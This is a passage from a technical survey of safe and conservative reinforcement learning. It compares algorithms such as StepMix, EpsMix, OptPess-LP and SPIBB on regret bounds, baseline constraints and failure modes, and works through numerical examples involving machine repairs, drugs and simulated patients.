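The calculation of $\rho$ assumes that the value of the mixture is a weighted average of the two candidates' values. That is true here because they differ at only one step. Both follow the baseline at step 1, so they arrive in the same states with the same probabilities. Both follow the optimistic policy from step 3 onwards. The coin toss at step 2 therefore decides which of the two candidates the learner has played in that episode, and

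$$V^{\pi_k}=(1-\rho)\,V^{\pi^{(j)}}+\rho\,V^{\pi^{(j-1)}}\ \ge\ (1-\rho)\,\underline V^{(j)}+\rho\,\underline V^{(j-1)}=\gamma.$$

A separate coin toss at every step would not have this property. Suppose a two-step episode pays 1 if the learner takes action A twice or action B twice, and 0 otherwise. "Always A" and "always B" both have value 1, but a learner that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between A and B has value 1/2. Mixing two safe policies this way can produce an unsafe one.

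### Anchor policies

As in CUCB-VI, the tested policies depend on the data that the learner uses to evaluate them. Separating out the fixed function $V^*$ works well only if a policy's value approaches $V^*$, and the values of candidates that start with the baseline may never do so. For example, the value of $\pi^{(H)}$ is always $\Delta_b$ below the optimum.

Li and colleagues therefore use a different fixed function for each candidate. Anchor policy $\pi^{*,(j)}$ follows the baseline for the first $j$ steps and behaves optimally afterwards. Nobody knows this policy, but it does not depend on the data, and $\pi^{(j)}$ approaches it in value as the learner's estimates improve. There are only $H+1$ anchors, so a union bound over them adds only a logarithm. With $n$ steps left and $N$ earlier visits to the state-action pair at that step, the pessimistic value of a pair is

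$$\underline Q_n=r+\sum\hat p\,\underline V_{n-1}-3\sqrt{\frac{\beta^*\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\tilde V_{n-1})}{N}}-\frac{22H^2\beta}{N}-\frac2H\sum\hat p\,\big(\tilde V_{n-1}-\underline V_{n-1}\big),$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\beta^*$ is a logarithm and $\beta$ is roughly $S$ times as large. The square root covers the main error in the anchor's value and doesn't grow with $S$. The number of states enters only through a term that shrinks like $1/N$.

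The upper limit has the same form, with 14 in place of 22 and $1/H$ in place of $2/H$. It only has to exceed the anchor's value, whereas the lower limit also has to allow for the difference between the anchor and the policy the learner would play.

### What the stricter condition costs

The anchors also show why StepMix eventually stops relying on the baseline. Each anchor is at least as good as the baseline, because it behaves optimally once it stops following it. In an episode where the learner doesn't play the pure optimistic policy, the certified value is at most $\gamma=V_b-\kappa$. The gap between the anchors' value and the certified value is therefore at least $\kappa$. Over $m$ such episodes, the confidence widths limit the sum of these gaps, so up to logarithms and constants

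$$m\kappa\ \le\ \sqrt{H^3SA\,m}+H^3S^2A,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m\ \lesssim\ H^3SA\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac S\kappa\Big).$$

Each of these episodes adds up to $\Delta_b$ to the regret beyond what the widths account for. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, StepMix never violates the condition and its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK}+H^3S^2A+H^3SA\,\Delta_b\Big(\frac1{\kappa^2}+\frac S\kappa\Big).$$

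The first term is the best possible rate without any condition, and the extra term hardly grows with $K$. If $\gamma=0$, the extra term disappears because pessimistic values are never below zero.

The extra term exceeds the lower bound for the weaker cumulative condition, $H^3SA\Delta_b/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_b))$, by a factor that depends on $S$, $\kappa$ and $\Delta_b$, although Li and colleagues describe the difference as a constant factor. The part with $1/\kappa^2$ is larger than the bound by a factor of $1+\Delta_b/\kappa$, and the part with $S/\kappa$ by a factor of $S(\kappa+\Delta_b)$. For the earlier process with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, where the baseline has value 12, the best policy has value 16 and $\kappa=1.2$, these factors are about 4 and 52. In episodes, the lower bound corresponds to 64,000, the part with $1/\kappa^2$ to 280,000 and the part with $S/\kappa$ to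 3.3 million.

Some increase is plausible because, under the per-episode condition, an exploratory episode that goes well doesn't help make up for shortfalls in later ones. Under the cumulative condition it does, which is where $\kappa+\Delta_b$ comes from. But the paper has no separate lower bound for the per-episode condition, so how much of the increase is necessary is unknown.

### One coin toss per episode

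EpsMix, a simpler algorithm in the same paper, evaluates only the baseline and the optimistic policy, with no intermediate candidates. Before each episode, it picks one of the two at random and follows it throughout. If the pessimistic values are 10 for the baseline and 5 for the optimistic policy, and $\gamma=9$, it plays the optimistic policy with probability 0.2. For any two policies, the value of this random choice is the weighted average of their values, so the certified value is again $\gamma$. EpsMix has the same regret bound as StepMix.

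The guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. Every patient has an expected outcome of at least 9 before the toss, but about one in five then receives a treatment policy whose expected outcome may be only 5.

Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative for this reason, but StepMix has a similar weakness. Its coin affects only one step, so the learner could toss it before the episode with the same result. In the four-step example, 40% of episodes then follow $\pi^{(1)}$, whose certified value of 2.2 is below the threshold. StepMix mixes policies that are more alike, which usually makes the shortfall smaller, but a single step can determine the outcome of the whole episode, as when one action breaks the machine.

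A learner could avoid randomising by always playing $\pi^{(j)}$, the candidate that passes, but it might then never learn about an action that only the next candidate takes. Trying an action it knows nothing about carries some chance of a bad episode, and randomisation spreads that chance evenly over the episodes.

### A first test

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on a randomly generated decision process with five states, five actions and three steps. The baseline chose actions at random but favoured those with higher optimal values. Over ten trials, StepMix and EpsMix both converged to the optimal policy without falling below the threshold, at every combination of baseline and threshold tested. BPI-UCBVI, an unconstrained optimistic algorithm, also converged but fell below the threshold in early episodes. EpsMix was slightly faster than StepMix. A higher threshold delayed both, and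 a better baseline improved their performance throughout.

Both algorithms began by playing only the baseline for a while. With the published penalties, this phase can be long even for such a small process. With $\delta=0.1$ and 10,000 episodes, the term $22H^2\beta/N$ alone exceeds 3, the largest possible total reward, until a state-action pair has about 4,700 visits at a given step. The constants in the proof are far more pessimistic and allow more than $10^{17}$ episodes before the learner can rely on the optimistic policy.

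### When safety is a separate cost

In many applications, the learner must avoid dangers other than low reward. For example, a car should reach its destination quickly without crossing the middle of the road. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Each state-action pair has an unknown cost between 0 and 1 as well as a reward, and the learner should maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost of every episode at or below a limit $\tau$. The learner starts with a policy $\pi_0$ whose cost $c^0$ is strictly below $\tau$, and the margin is $\kappa=\tau-c^0$. The threshold on reward is the special case in which the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward and $\tau=H-\gamma$.

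The OptPess-LP algorithm is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It adds one bonus to the estimated rewards and another to the estimated costs. It then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is at most $\tau$, and plays that policy. The bonuses may at first be so large that no policy meets this limit, so the learner follows $\pi_0$ until the inflated cost of $\pi_0$ is below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$.

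Limiting a separate cost makes the problem harder over a long run. With a threshold on reward, the best policy has a value well above $\gamma$, so moderate uncertainty no longer excludes it. With a separate cost, the best permitted policy often has a true cost of exactly $\tau$, because more reward usually comes with more cost, so any pessimism about its cost excludes it.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which aims at tighter cost pessimism and reward optimism, shows in its proof how much this exclusion matters. Mix the best permitted policy with the baseline, and let $w^*$ and $w_b$ be the cost uncertainties of the two. The mixture passes the pessimistic test if the weight on the best policy is

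$$\frac{\kappa-w_b}{\kappa+w^*-w_b}.$$

With $\kappa=1.2$, $w^*=0.3$ and $w_b=0.1$, the weight is 0.79, so the baseline makes up 21% of the mixture. The baseline's share is $w^*/(\kappa+w^*-w_b)$, which shrinks only as fast as the uncertainty. Over $K$ episodes, the resulting losses add up to order $\sqrt K$ times $H/\kappa$. The reward bonus needs a similar factor, because the learner's choice must look at least as good as a policy that the test excludes.

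The margin thus multiplies the leading term of the regret, whereas in StepMix it affects only an additive term. The algorithm in *DOPE* (2021), short for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration, also chooses the most favourable transition model in its confidence set. It first plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, until its planning problem is certain to have a solution. The following table gives the rates from Li and colleagues, and its last column compares them with $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ for 10 states, 20 steps and $\kappa=1.2$.

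| Algorithm | Condition in every episode | Leading term of the regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | limit on a separate cost | $\frac1\kappa\sqrt{H^6S^3AK}$ | 745 |
| DOPE | limit on a separate cost | $\frac1\kappa\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$ | 236 |
| StepMix, EpsMix | minimum expected reward | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 1 |

Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to linear programming rather than to the harder problem. A Bernstein bound depends on the variance of the policy's own value function, so a constraint that uses one is not linear. StepMix avoids this by evaluating a short list of candidate policies instead of searching over all safe policies.

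They also compared the four algorithms on a random process with four states, two actions and three steps, again over ten trials. None violated the condition. DOPE was the first to stop following the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never stopped following it, so its regret grew in proportion to $K$.

The rule for leaving $\pi_0$ explains this. On a process of that size, OptPess-LP adds $13\sqrt{Z/N}$ to the cost of every step, where $Z$ is a logarithm. With a margin of 0.3, $\delta=0.1$ and 100,000 episodes, the baseline would need about 1.4 million visits to each pair it uses, at each step, which is 14 times the number of episodes. The test also somewhat favors StepMix, because the cost was just the reward rewritten as a cost, which is the only kind StepMix can handle.

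Liu and colleagues have a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for learners that know $c^0$ but no policy that achieves it. It starts with a limit stricter than $\tau$ and relaxes it over time. Single episodes may exceed $\tau$, but the net total violation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones, stays below a bound that doesn't depend on $K$. That bound is of order $H^5S^3A/\kappa^2$, which is 11 billion for the process with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps. An episode's cost there is at most 20, so the guarantee is of little use for any realistic run.

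When there are too many states to count visits to each one, theorists often assume that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on known features. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that earlier algorithms for this setting either violated the constraint or needed exponential computation. For a single constraint, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$ with no violation in any episode, and its computation time doesn't depend on the number of states.

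### Overriding the exploring policy midway

All these algorithms choose a policy before the episode and then follow it to the end. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep an account during the episode. Let $Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected remaining reward from taking action $a$ now and following the baseline $\bar\pi$ afterwards. With high probability, the actions $a_i$ that the learner takes in states $s_i$ must satisfy

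$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max\big\{V^{\bar\pi}(s_i)-Q^{\bar\pi}(s_i,a_i),\,0\big\}\ \le\ \eta$$

at every step $t$ of every episode. Each term is the loss from one action compared with the baseline's choice, and later gains can't offset it. Since the condition counts the actions actually taken, it leaves no room for a lottery.

Choosing half capacity over a full repair for the broken machine loses $1/6$ each time, when the end of a long episode is still far away. A budget of $\eta=0.5$ therefore allows three such choices per episode.

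The learner starts each episode with a UCBVI policy. It keeps a running total of upper bounds on its losses and switches to the baseline once the total exceeds $\eta/2$. The action that triggers the switch may be harmful, so Xu and colleagues assume that no single action ever loses more than $\eta/2$, which in effect excludes catastrophic actions. The stress test, which always breaks the machine, loses 1.5 at once, so the budget $\eta$ would have to be at least 3 for the assumption to hold.

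If the learner always explored at the start of an episode and then switched, it would never explore states that occur only later. Xu and colleagues solve this by having it remember the state in which it switched. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again and then resumes exploring. It continues like this until it has collected $H$ exploratory steps, which together form one complete UCBVI episode. (For this to be exact, the exploring policy has to count the collected steps, whereas the printed rule uses the step of the actual episode.)

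The learner here recomputes its baseline after every episode, whereas StepMix keeps $\pi_b$ fixed. The new baseline is the policy with the best pessimistic value given all the data so far, so the requirement becomes stricter as the learner finds better actions.

Xu and colleagues assume that the worst-case diameter $\Upsilon$ is at most $H/2$, to make sure that the learner finds the remembered state again. This assumption is very restrictive. Under any policy, the learner spends at most $1/S$ of its time in at least one of the $S$ states, so visits to that state are at least $S$ steps apart on average. Hence $\Upsilon\ge S-1$, and episodes need at least $2(S-1)$ steps.

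The regret bound is of order $\sqrt K$, but its largest term contains the factor $H^3S/\eta$. Xu and colleagues say the condition increases the bound by a constant factor. With the problem sizes in their sepsis test, this constant is more than a million.

### Simulated patients

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Xu and colleagues used a simulator that earlier researchers had built from hospital records, with 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Each episode simulates one patient for 20 steps, and the reward depends on survival. Over 50,000 simulated patients, the algorithm's regret levelled off at a rate similar to UCBVI's and CUCB-VI's, and a larger budget brought its regret closer to theirs. The algorithm met the condition most of the time, while UCBVI and CUCB-VI violated it far more often.

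The theorem guarantees no violations with high probability, but it doesn't apply to this test, because with 750 states its assumption on the diameter would require episodes of about 1,500 steps. The baseline was also weak at first. It was learned from 500 random episodes, or 10,000 steps, which is fewer than the 18,750 state-action pairs, so staying close to it doesn't protect the first patients much.

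The HIV test used a simulator with six continuous variables and four drug combinations. Each episode covered 1,000 days, with a decision every five days. The states never repeat exactly, so Xu and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and resumed exploring in any state close to the remembered one. Over 1,000 episodes, their algorithm violated the condition much less often than ordinary deep Q-learning. Its best returns, in millions, were 3.84, 3.72 and 3.78 for budgets of 40, 60 and 100. Q-learning with occasional random actions reached 3.82, and an algorithm that always plays the pessimistic policy reached 3.75. These figures have standard errors or deviations of up to 0.09, so they show that the condition did little harm to performance, but not that it helped.

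### Leaving the decision to a person

The policy certificates of Dann and colleagues also apply to single episodes, but they don't restrict what the learner does. A person decides whether the reported interval and the bound $U_k$ on how far the policy is from optimal are good enough. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with guarantees that apply only to the final policy, which don't help an auditor who has to approve a decision today.

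A certificate can serve as a safety test even if the baseline's value is unknown. Since $V^*\ge V_b$, a policy with $U_k\le\kappa$ has a value of at least $V_b-\kappa=\gamma$. This test is stricter than necessary when the baseline is far from optimal. If the baseline has value 12, the best policy has value 16 and $\kappa=1.2$, a policy needs a value of at least 14.8 to pass, although 10.8 would be enough. The lower end of the reported interval gives a better test in that case.

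Replacing every uncertified policy with the baseline keeps each episode safe but may also stop the learning, since the certificates improve only with data on actions the baseline avoids. Dann and colleagues show that computing certificates can make optimistic exploration more efficient, but their result assumes that the learner plays the policies it proposes.

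## What happens when the assumptions are relaxed or fail?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the baseline policy's value is known, that there are few enough states for the learner to count visits to each, and that the process is a fixed MDP. Dropping some assumptions only slows the learner. Without ergodicity, for example, lower confidence bounds stay valid but become too loose to permit much exploration. If other assumptions fail, the learner can certify a bad policy with high confidence.

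### When the baseline's value is unknown

A learner that only has an interval for $V_b$ can use the upper end to set the requirement and the lower end to credit baseline episodes, as in the version without resets. Garcelon and colleagues suggest this for CUCB-VI too. COPTIMIST, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, does the same.

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the learner knows only that $V_b$ lies between 9.6 and 10.4. The requirement is then 9.36 per episode, and a baseline episode counts as 9.6, so it adds 0.24 to the budget. If $V_b$ were known to be 10, it would add 1. The learner therefore needs 39 baseline episodes before it can try a policy it knows nothing about, compared with nine when $V_b$ is known.

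If the baseline's true value is 10 and $\alpha=0.1$, the budget grows only once the radius of the interval is below $\alpha V_b/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.53. If the total reward of an episode ranges from 0 to 20, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.001 requires about 5,500 baseline episodes to reach that radius, or about 600,000 to reach the smaller radius needed when $\alpha=0.01$. A company that has run its baseline for years may already have that many episodes, which is why both Garcelon and colleagues and Yang and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat the value as known.

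Garcelon and colleagues expect that better strategies exist, and with fixed-length episodes there is a simple one. The two ends of the interval can't both be the true value. If the learner has played the baseline $n_b$ times and would have explored $m$ times after the next episode, the condition is equivalent to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\underline V(\pi_j)\ \ge\ \big[(1-\alpha)m-\alpha n_b\big]\,V_b.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and at least nine baseline episodes for each exploratory one, the right side is zero or negative, and the condition holds for any $V_b$. So the learner can start exploring after nine baseline episodes, just as it could if it knew $V_b$. It needs an upper bound on $V_b$ only to explore more often than once in ten episodes, and it never needs a lower bound.

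### When only records of the baseline exist

Sometimes the learner has no baseline policy but does have records of how an earlier operator behaved. Li and colleagues assume that the records come from an unknown behaviour policy $\mu$ whose value $V^\mu$ is above the threshold $\gamma$. The learner first computes a policy from the records with VI-LCB, a pessimistic version of value iteration that uses lower confidence bounds, then gives it to StepMix as the baseline.

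The learned policy may be worse than $\mu$, so the proof divides the margin in half. Let $\bar\kappa=(V^\mu-\gamma)/2$. With about

$$n\approx\frac{H^5SA}{\bar\kappa^2}$$

recorded episodes, up to constants and logarithms, the learned policy is at most $\bar\kappa$ worse than $\mu$. It is then still $\bar\kappa$ above the threshold, and StepMix can use this second half for exploration. With high probability it never violates the per-episode condition. The regret bound has the same form as before, with $\bar\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$ and a baseline gap that is larger by $\bar\kappa$.

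For the earlier process with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, let $V^\mu=12$ and $\gamma=10.8$. Then $\bar\kappa=0.6$, and the formula gives a requirement of about 440 million recorded episodes. The smaller margin also raises the limit on the number of episodes in which the learner doesn't use the optimistic policy. The first part of that limit grows from 280,000 to 1.1 million, and the second from 3.3 million to 6.7 million.

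Li and colleagues tested this with 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes on the same kind of five-state random process as before, with $\gamma=2.2$. Learning the baseline from records hardly affected the performance of StepMix or EpsMix. With 8,000 episodes, both algorithms started from a better baseline and converged faster, but the larger dataset also came from a better behaviour policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of more data. Both datasets were also smaller than the theorem requires. Even if $\mu$ had earned the maximum of 3 in every episode, the formula would give 38,000 episodes before including constants and logarithms.

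### Improving a policy without exploring

Some operators can't let a learner experiment at all. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) mentions software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, and crop treatments whose results take years to appear. A bad update could remain in use for a long time. In offline safe policy improvement, the learner gets a fixed dataset and must return a policy that is, with high probability, at least about as good as the baseline.

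One approach is to test a candidate policy on old data before deploying it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a lower confidence limit on a policy's expected total reward from episodes that other policies generated. The method uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to old episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between two treatments, and the candidate always chooses the first. If episodes last three steps, on average one in eight matches the candidate's choices. Each matching episode gets a weight of 8, and the others get zero.

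With 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that the data these methods need grows exponentially with episode length.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the episodes to find one promising candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the lower confidence limit on the candidate's performance reaches a level chosen by the user, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it reports no solution. Because the candidate doesn't depend on the test data, an inequality for a fixed policy is enough. CUCB-VI doesn't separate its data this way, so it needs the wider L1 sets.

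The lower limit can come from a concentration inequality, which is always valid but very conservative. In 100,000 trials on a skewed distribution, a 95% limit of this kind never failed. A bootstrap limit, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is tighter but relies on an approximation. It failed about 5% of the time, as intended. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such limits semi-safe.

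Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy in $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $\min\{1,k\delta\}$. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing, although Thomas notes that it may not be tight. CUCB-VI's guarantee does not weaken in this way because its good event covers the whole run.

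Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), instead copies the baseline's probability of taking an action when the state-action pair has fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. Suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C has too few observations. The new policy still takes C with probability 0.2, and takes whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value with probability 0.8.

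The proof limits how much worse than the baseline this policy can be, but the required counts are very large. Suppose a grid has 25 states and four actions, with a discount factor of 0.95, a total discounted reward of at most 1, and $\delta=0.05$. To limit the loss to 0.1 without relying on an estimated improvement, $N_\wedge$ must be about 33 million. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirement as substantial. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) computes the threshold for a given loss by binary search, and aims to reduce the data needed by using known structure in the decision process.

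In practice, Laroche and colleagues treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune. For each environment, they ran 100,000 trials, each time generating a dataset, training a policy and measuring its performance. SPIBB did better than the existing methods on average and in the worst runs. A variant that is also allowed to reduce the probability of a rarely observed action has no safety proof, but was even safer in the tests.

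SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) has been described as the pessimistic counterpart of optimism. If the baseline never takes an action, the dataset contains no observations of it, so SPIBB never takes it either, even after running the new policy and collecting more data. A conservative online learner would try the action after saving up a budget, but someone would have to bear the result of the first attempt.

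### Too many states to count

When states are too numerous to count, a learner needs some way to generalise from the states it has seen. A linear MDP, which Yang and colleagues call low-rank, describes each state-action pair by $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$. Rewards and transition probabilities are exactly linear in these features:

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad p(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

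Here $\theta$ and $\mu(s')$ are unknown and may change with the step. The expected remaining reward of any policy is then also linear in the features, so the learner estimates $d$ numbers per step, regardless of the number of states.

Yang and colleagues combine their budget argument with LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that estimates values by least squares. Up to logarithms, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

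$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}+\frac{d^3H^4\Delta_b}{\alpha V_b(\alpha V_b+\Delta_b)},$$

while their lower bound has $d^2H^3$ in both places. Take ten features, 20 steps, $\alpha=0.1$, a baseline of value 12 and a best policy of value 16. By the earlier budget formula, the upper bound corresponds to about 6.4 million baseline episodes and the lower bound to about 32,000. The gap isn't specific to conservative learning, since LSVI-UCB doesn't match the lower bound for unconstrained learning either.

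COPTIMIST needs neither a linear model nor a finite number of states. It searches a set of randomised policies, and evaluates each policy $\pi$ with a weight for every past episode $\tau$:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{q(\tau\mid\pi)}{\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j<k}q(\tau\mid\pi_j)},$$

where $q(\tau\mid\pi)$ is the probability of that episode under $\pi$. The transition probabilities are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and the learner doesn't have to know them. Capping large weights introduces some bias but makes the estimate more stable. COPTIMIST proposes the policy with the highest upper limit and plays it only if the lower limits of all the exploratory policies, recalculated with current data, pass the usual test. In the most favourable case covered by the theorem, its regret grows like $\sqrt K$, and playing the baseline adds only a term that is at most logarithmic in $K$.

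The theorem assumes that data from any policies in the set are informative about every other policy. The relevant measure is roughly the mean squared weight, which can be enormous. Suppose one policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.9 at every step and another takes it with probability 0.1. When the learner evaluates one with data from the other, the mean squared weight is 8.1 for one step and about 1.2 billion for ten. The experiments avoid this growth by drawing the policy's parameters at random once per episode, so that the weights depend only on how likely each set of parameters was.

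On a three-by-four grid, neither COPTIMIST nor CUCB-VI violated the condition, and CUCB-VI had lower regret. In a continuous version of Mountain Car, where CUCB-VI doesn't apply, COPTIMIST had no violations and performed almost as well as its unconstrained version. But the test required only half of the baseline's reward, and the researchers capped the bonuses by hand, so the proof no longer applies. With other caps, the learner was so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 episodes to converge.

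The same paper applies the test to neural networks. A separate network estimates the value of each proposed policy from stored transitions, and the paper measures uncertainty by resampling or by disagreement among several networks. On two simulated robots, a learner with five such networks met the condition most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate values, so the researchers had to make the test stricter to get fully conservative behaviour. These experiments used three runs each and baselines that happened to collect useful data.

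Guarantees for safe policy improvement mostly concern offline problems with finitely many states, as Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI*. They prove that a policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy, and they relate the quality of the learned representation to how well a learned model predicts rewards and transitions. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matches or exceeds strong alternatives, including the widely used PPO. Their theory compares each policy with the previous one, whereas a conservative learner must track its total reward relative to a fixed baseline.

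Two papers start from policies already known to be safe. The regret analysis in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, which roughly means that the true dynamics stay within its stated uncertainty. In a finite MDP, the corresponding property doesn't have to be assumed, because it follows with high probability from concentration inequalities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies policies outwards from an initial safe set. Its proof covers only policies connected to that set by a continuous path of safe policies, so it doesn't guarantee that the method will find a good policy that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

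### Certificates that are confidently false

The good event has probability at least $1-\delta$ only if a fixed MDP generated the data. The error probability $\delta$ covers unlucky samples from that MDP and doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong.

Suppose half of all patients tolerate a strong drug. It cures 90% of those who do and 20% of those who don't, while a standard drug cures 60% of everyone. The doctor can tell who tolerates the strong drug and prescribes accordingly, so the baseline cures 75%. The records don't include tolerance, so the learner sees only that the strong drug cured 90% of the 10,000 patients who received it, with a Hoeffding radius of 0.02.

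The learner therefore certifies that giving everyone the strong drug cures at least 88% of patients. The true figure is 55%, below the 67.5% that $\alpha=0.1$ requires. More records of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the learner adopts the policy and adds the new results to the old ones, its lower limit stays above 67.5% for about 15,500 patients. By then, about 3,100 fewer people have recovered than would have under the baseline.

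Thomas and colleagues note that their approach still works when a hidden variable makes states only partly observable, as long as the policies depend on what the learner observes. The error in the doctor example arises because the doctor's choice depended on information missing from the records. If the doctor had chosen the drug by coin toss, the records would have shown a cure rate of 55%.

Changes over time cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner observes the running machine from the earlier examples a million times while its breakdown probability is 0.1, and wear then raises that probability to 0.3. After another 100,000 observations, the pooled estimate is 0.118, with a radius of 0.003 at an error probability of $10^{-9}$. The learner certifies a gain of about 0.80 for full repairs, but the actual gain is now 0.625. Discarding old data would help, but it would widen the intervals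 and make the learner rely more on the baseline.

Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the process isn't stationary, and say that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. GenCB, the bandit algorithm that counts only rewards already received, depends less on stationarity. Its guarantee still holds if the other actions change, provided their rewards stay nonnegative and the baseline still pays its fixed amount.

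With linear features, a learner can be confident about actions it has never tried. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) points out that a single confidence set for the parameters limits the error at every state-action pair, including pairs in states the learner cannot reach. This depends on the linear model being correct. Suppose a drug has a mean reward of 0.4 at dose 0 and 0.6 at dose 1, and the learner fits a straight line to 10,000 observations at each dose. If the sample averages equal the true means, it predicts 0.8 at dose 2, with a lower limit of 0.74, even if the true mean there is 0.1. Without the linear assumption, the lower limit at dose 2 would be zero.

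The learner could allow for errors in the features if it were given a bound on their size. In this example, the true means differ from the best straight line by up to 0.175, which can change the prediction at dose 2 by up to 0.7. The corrected lower limit is 0.04, which is valid but hardly better than the limit without a model.

### Allowing for a changed environment

As a further precaution, the learner can keep the confidence set from shrinking below a fixed size. Let $\sigma$ be the largest change the learner wants to allow for in the transition probabilities of each state-action pair, measured by total variation, which is half the L1 distance. For the machine with full repairs, $\sigma=0.05$ matches the earlier L1 radius of 0.1, so the worst-case gain is again 0.75, and more data cannot raise the certified gain above that. If the conservative condition requires a higher gain, exploring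 with this policy always uses up budget.

Comparing with a fixed baseline value can also be too strict, because a machine that breaks down more often may earn less under the baseline policy too. Comparing both policies in the same changed process would be fairer, but Laroche and colleagues report that finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline is NP-hard.

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, published in August, determine how much data a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $H_0$ be the span of the optimal bias in the original process and $H_\sigma$ the corresponding span in the worst-case problem, both at least 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the required number of samples is

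$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} & \text{if }\varepsilon\ge\sigma H_0,\\ \min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if }\varepsilon<\sigma H_0.\end{cases}$$

The two cases arise because allowing for the change lowers the optimal gain by at most $\sigma H_0$. If this bound is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$, a learner can solve the original problem and ignore the change. Otherwise it must plan for the worst case, which may need more data. With ten states, five actions, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H_0=10$ and $H_\sigma=20$, the formula gives 5 million samples for $\sigma=0.0005$, 7 million for $\sigma=0.01$ and 25 million for $\sigma=0.1$.

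These results concern sample complexity, not safe exploration. They assume a simulator that returns samples of the next state for any state-action pair, so the learner never has to reach a state itself or bear the consequences of a bad action. They also assume that, in every process the set allows, every policy eventually settles into a single group of states.
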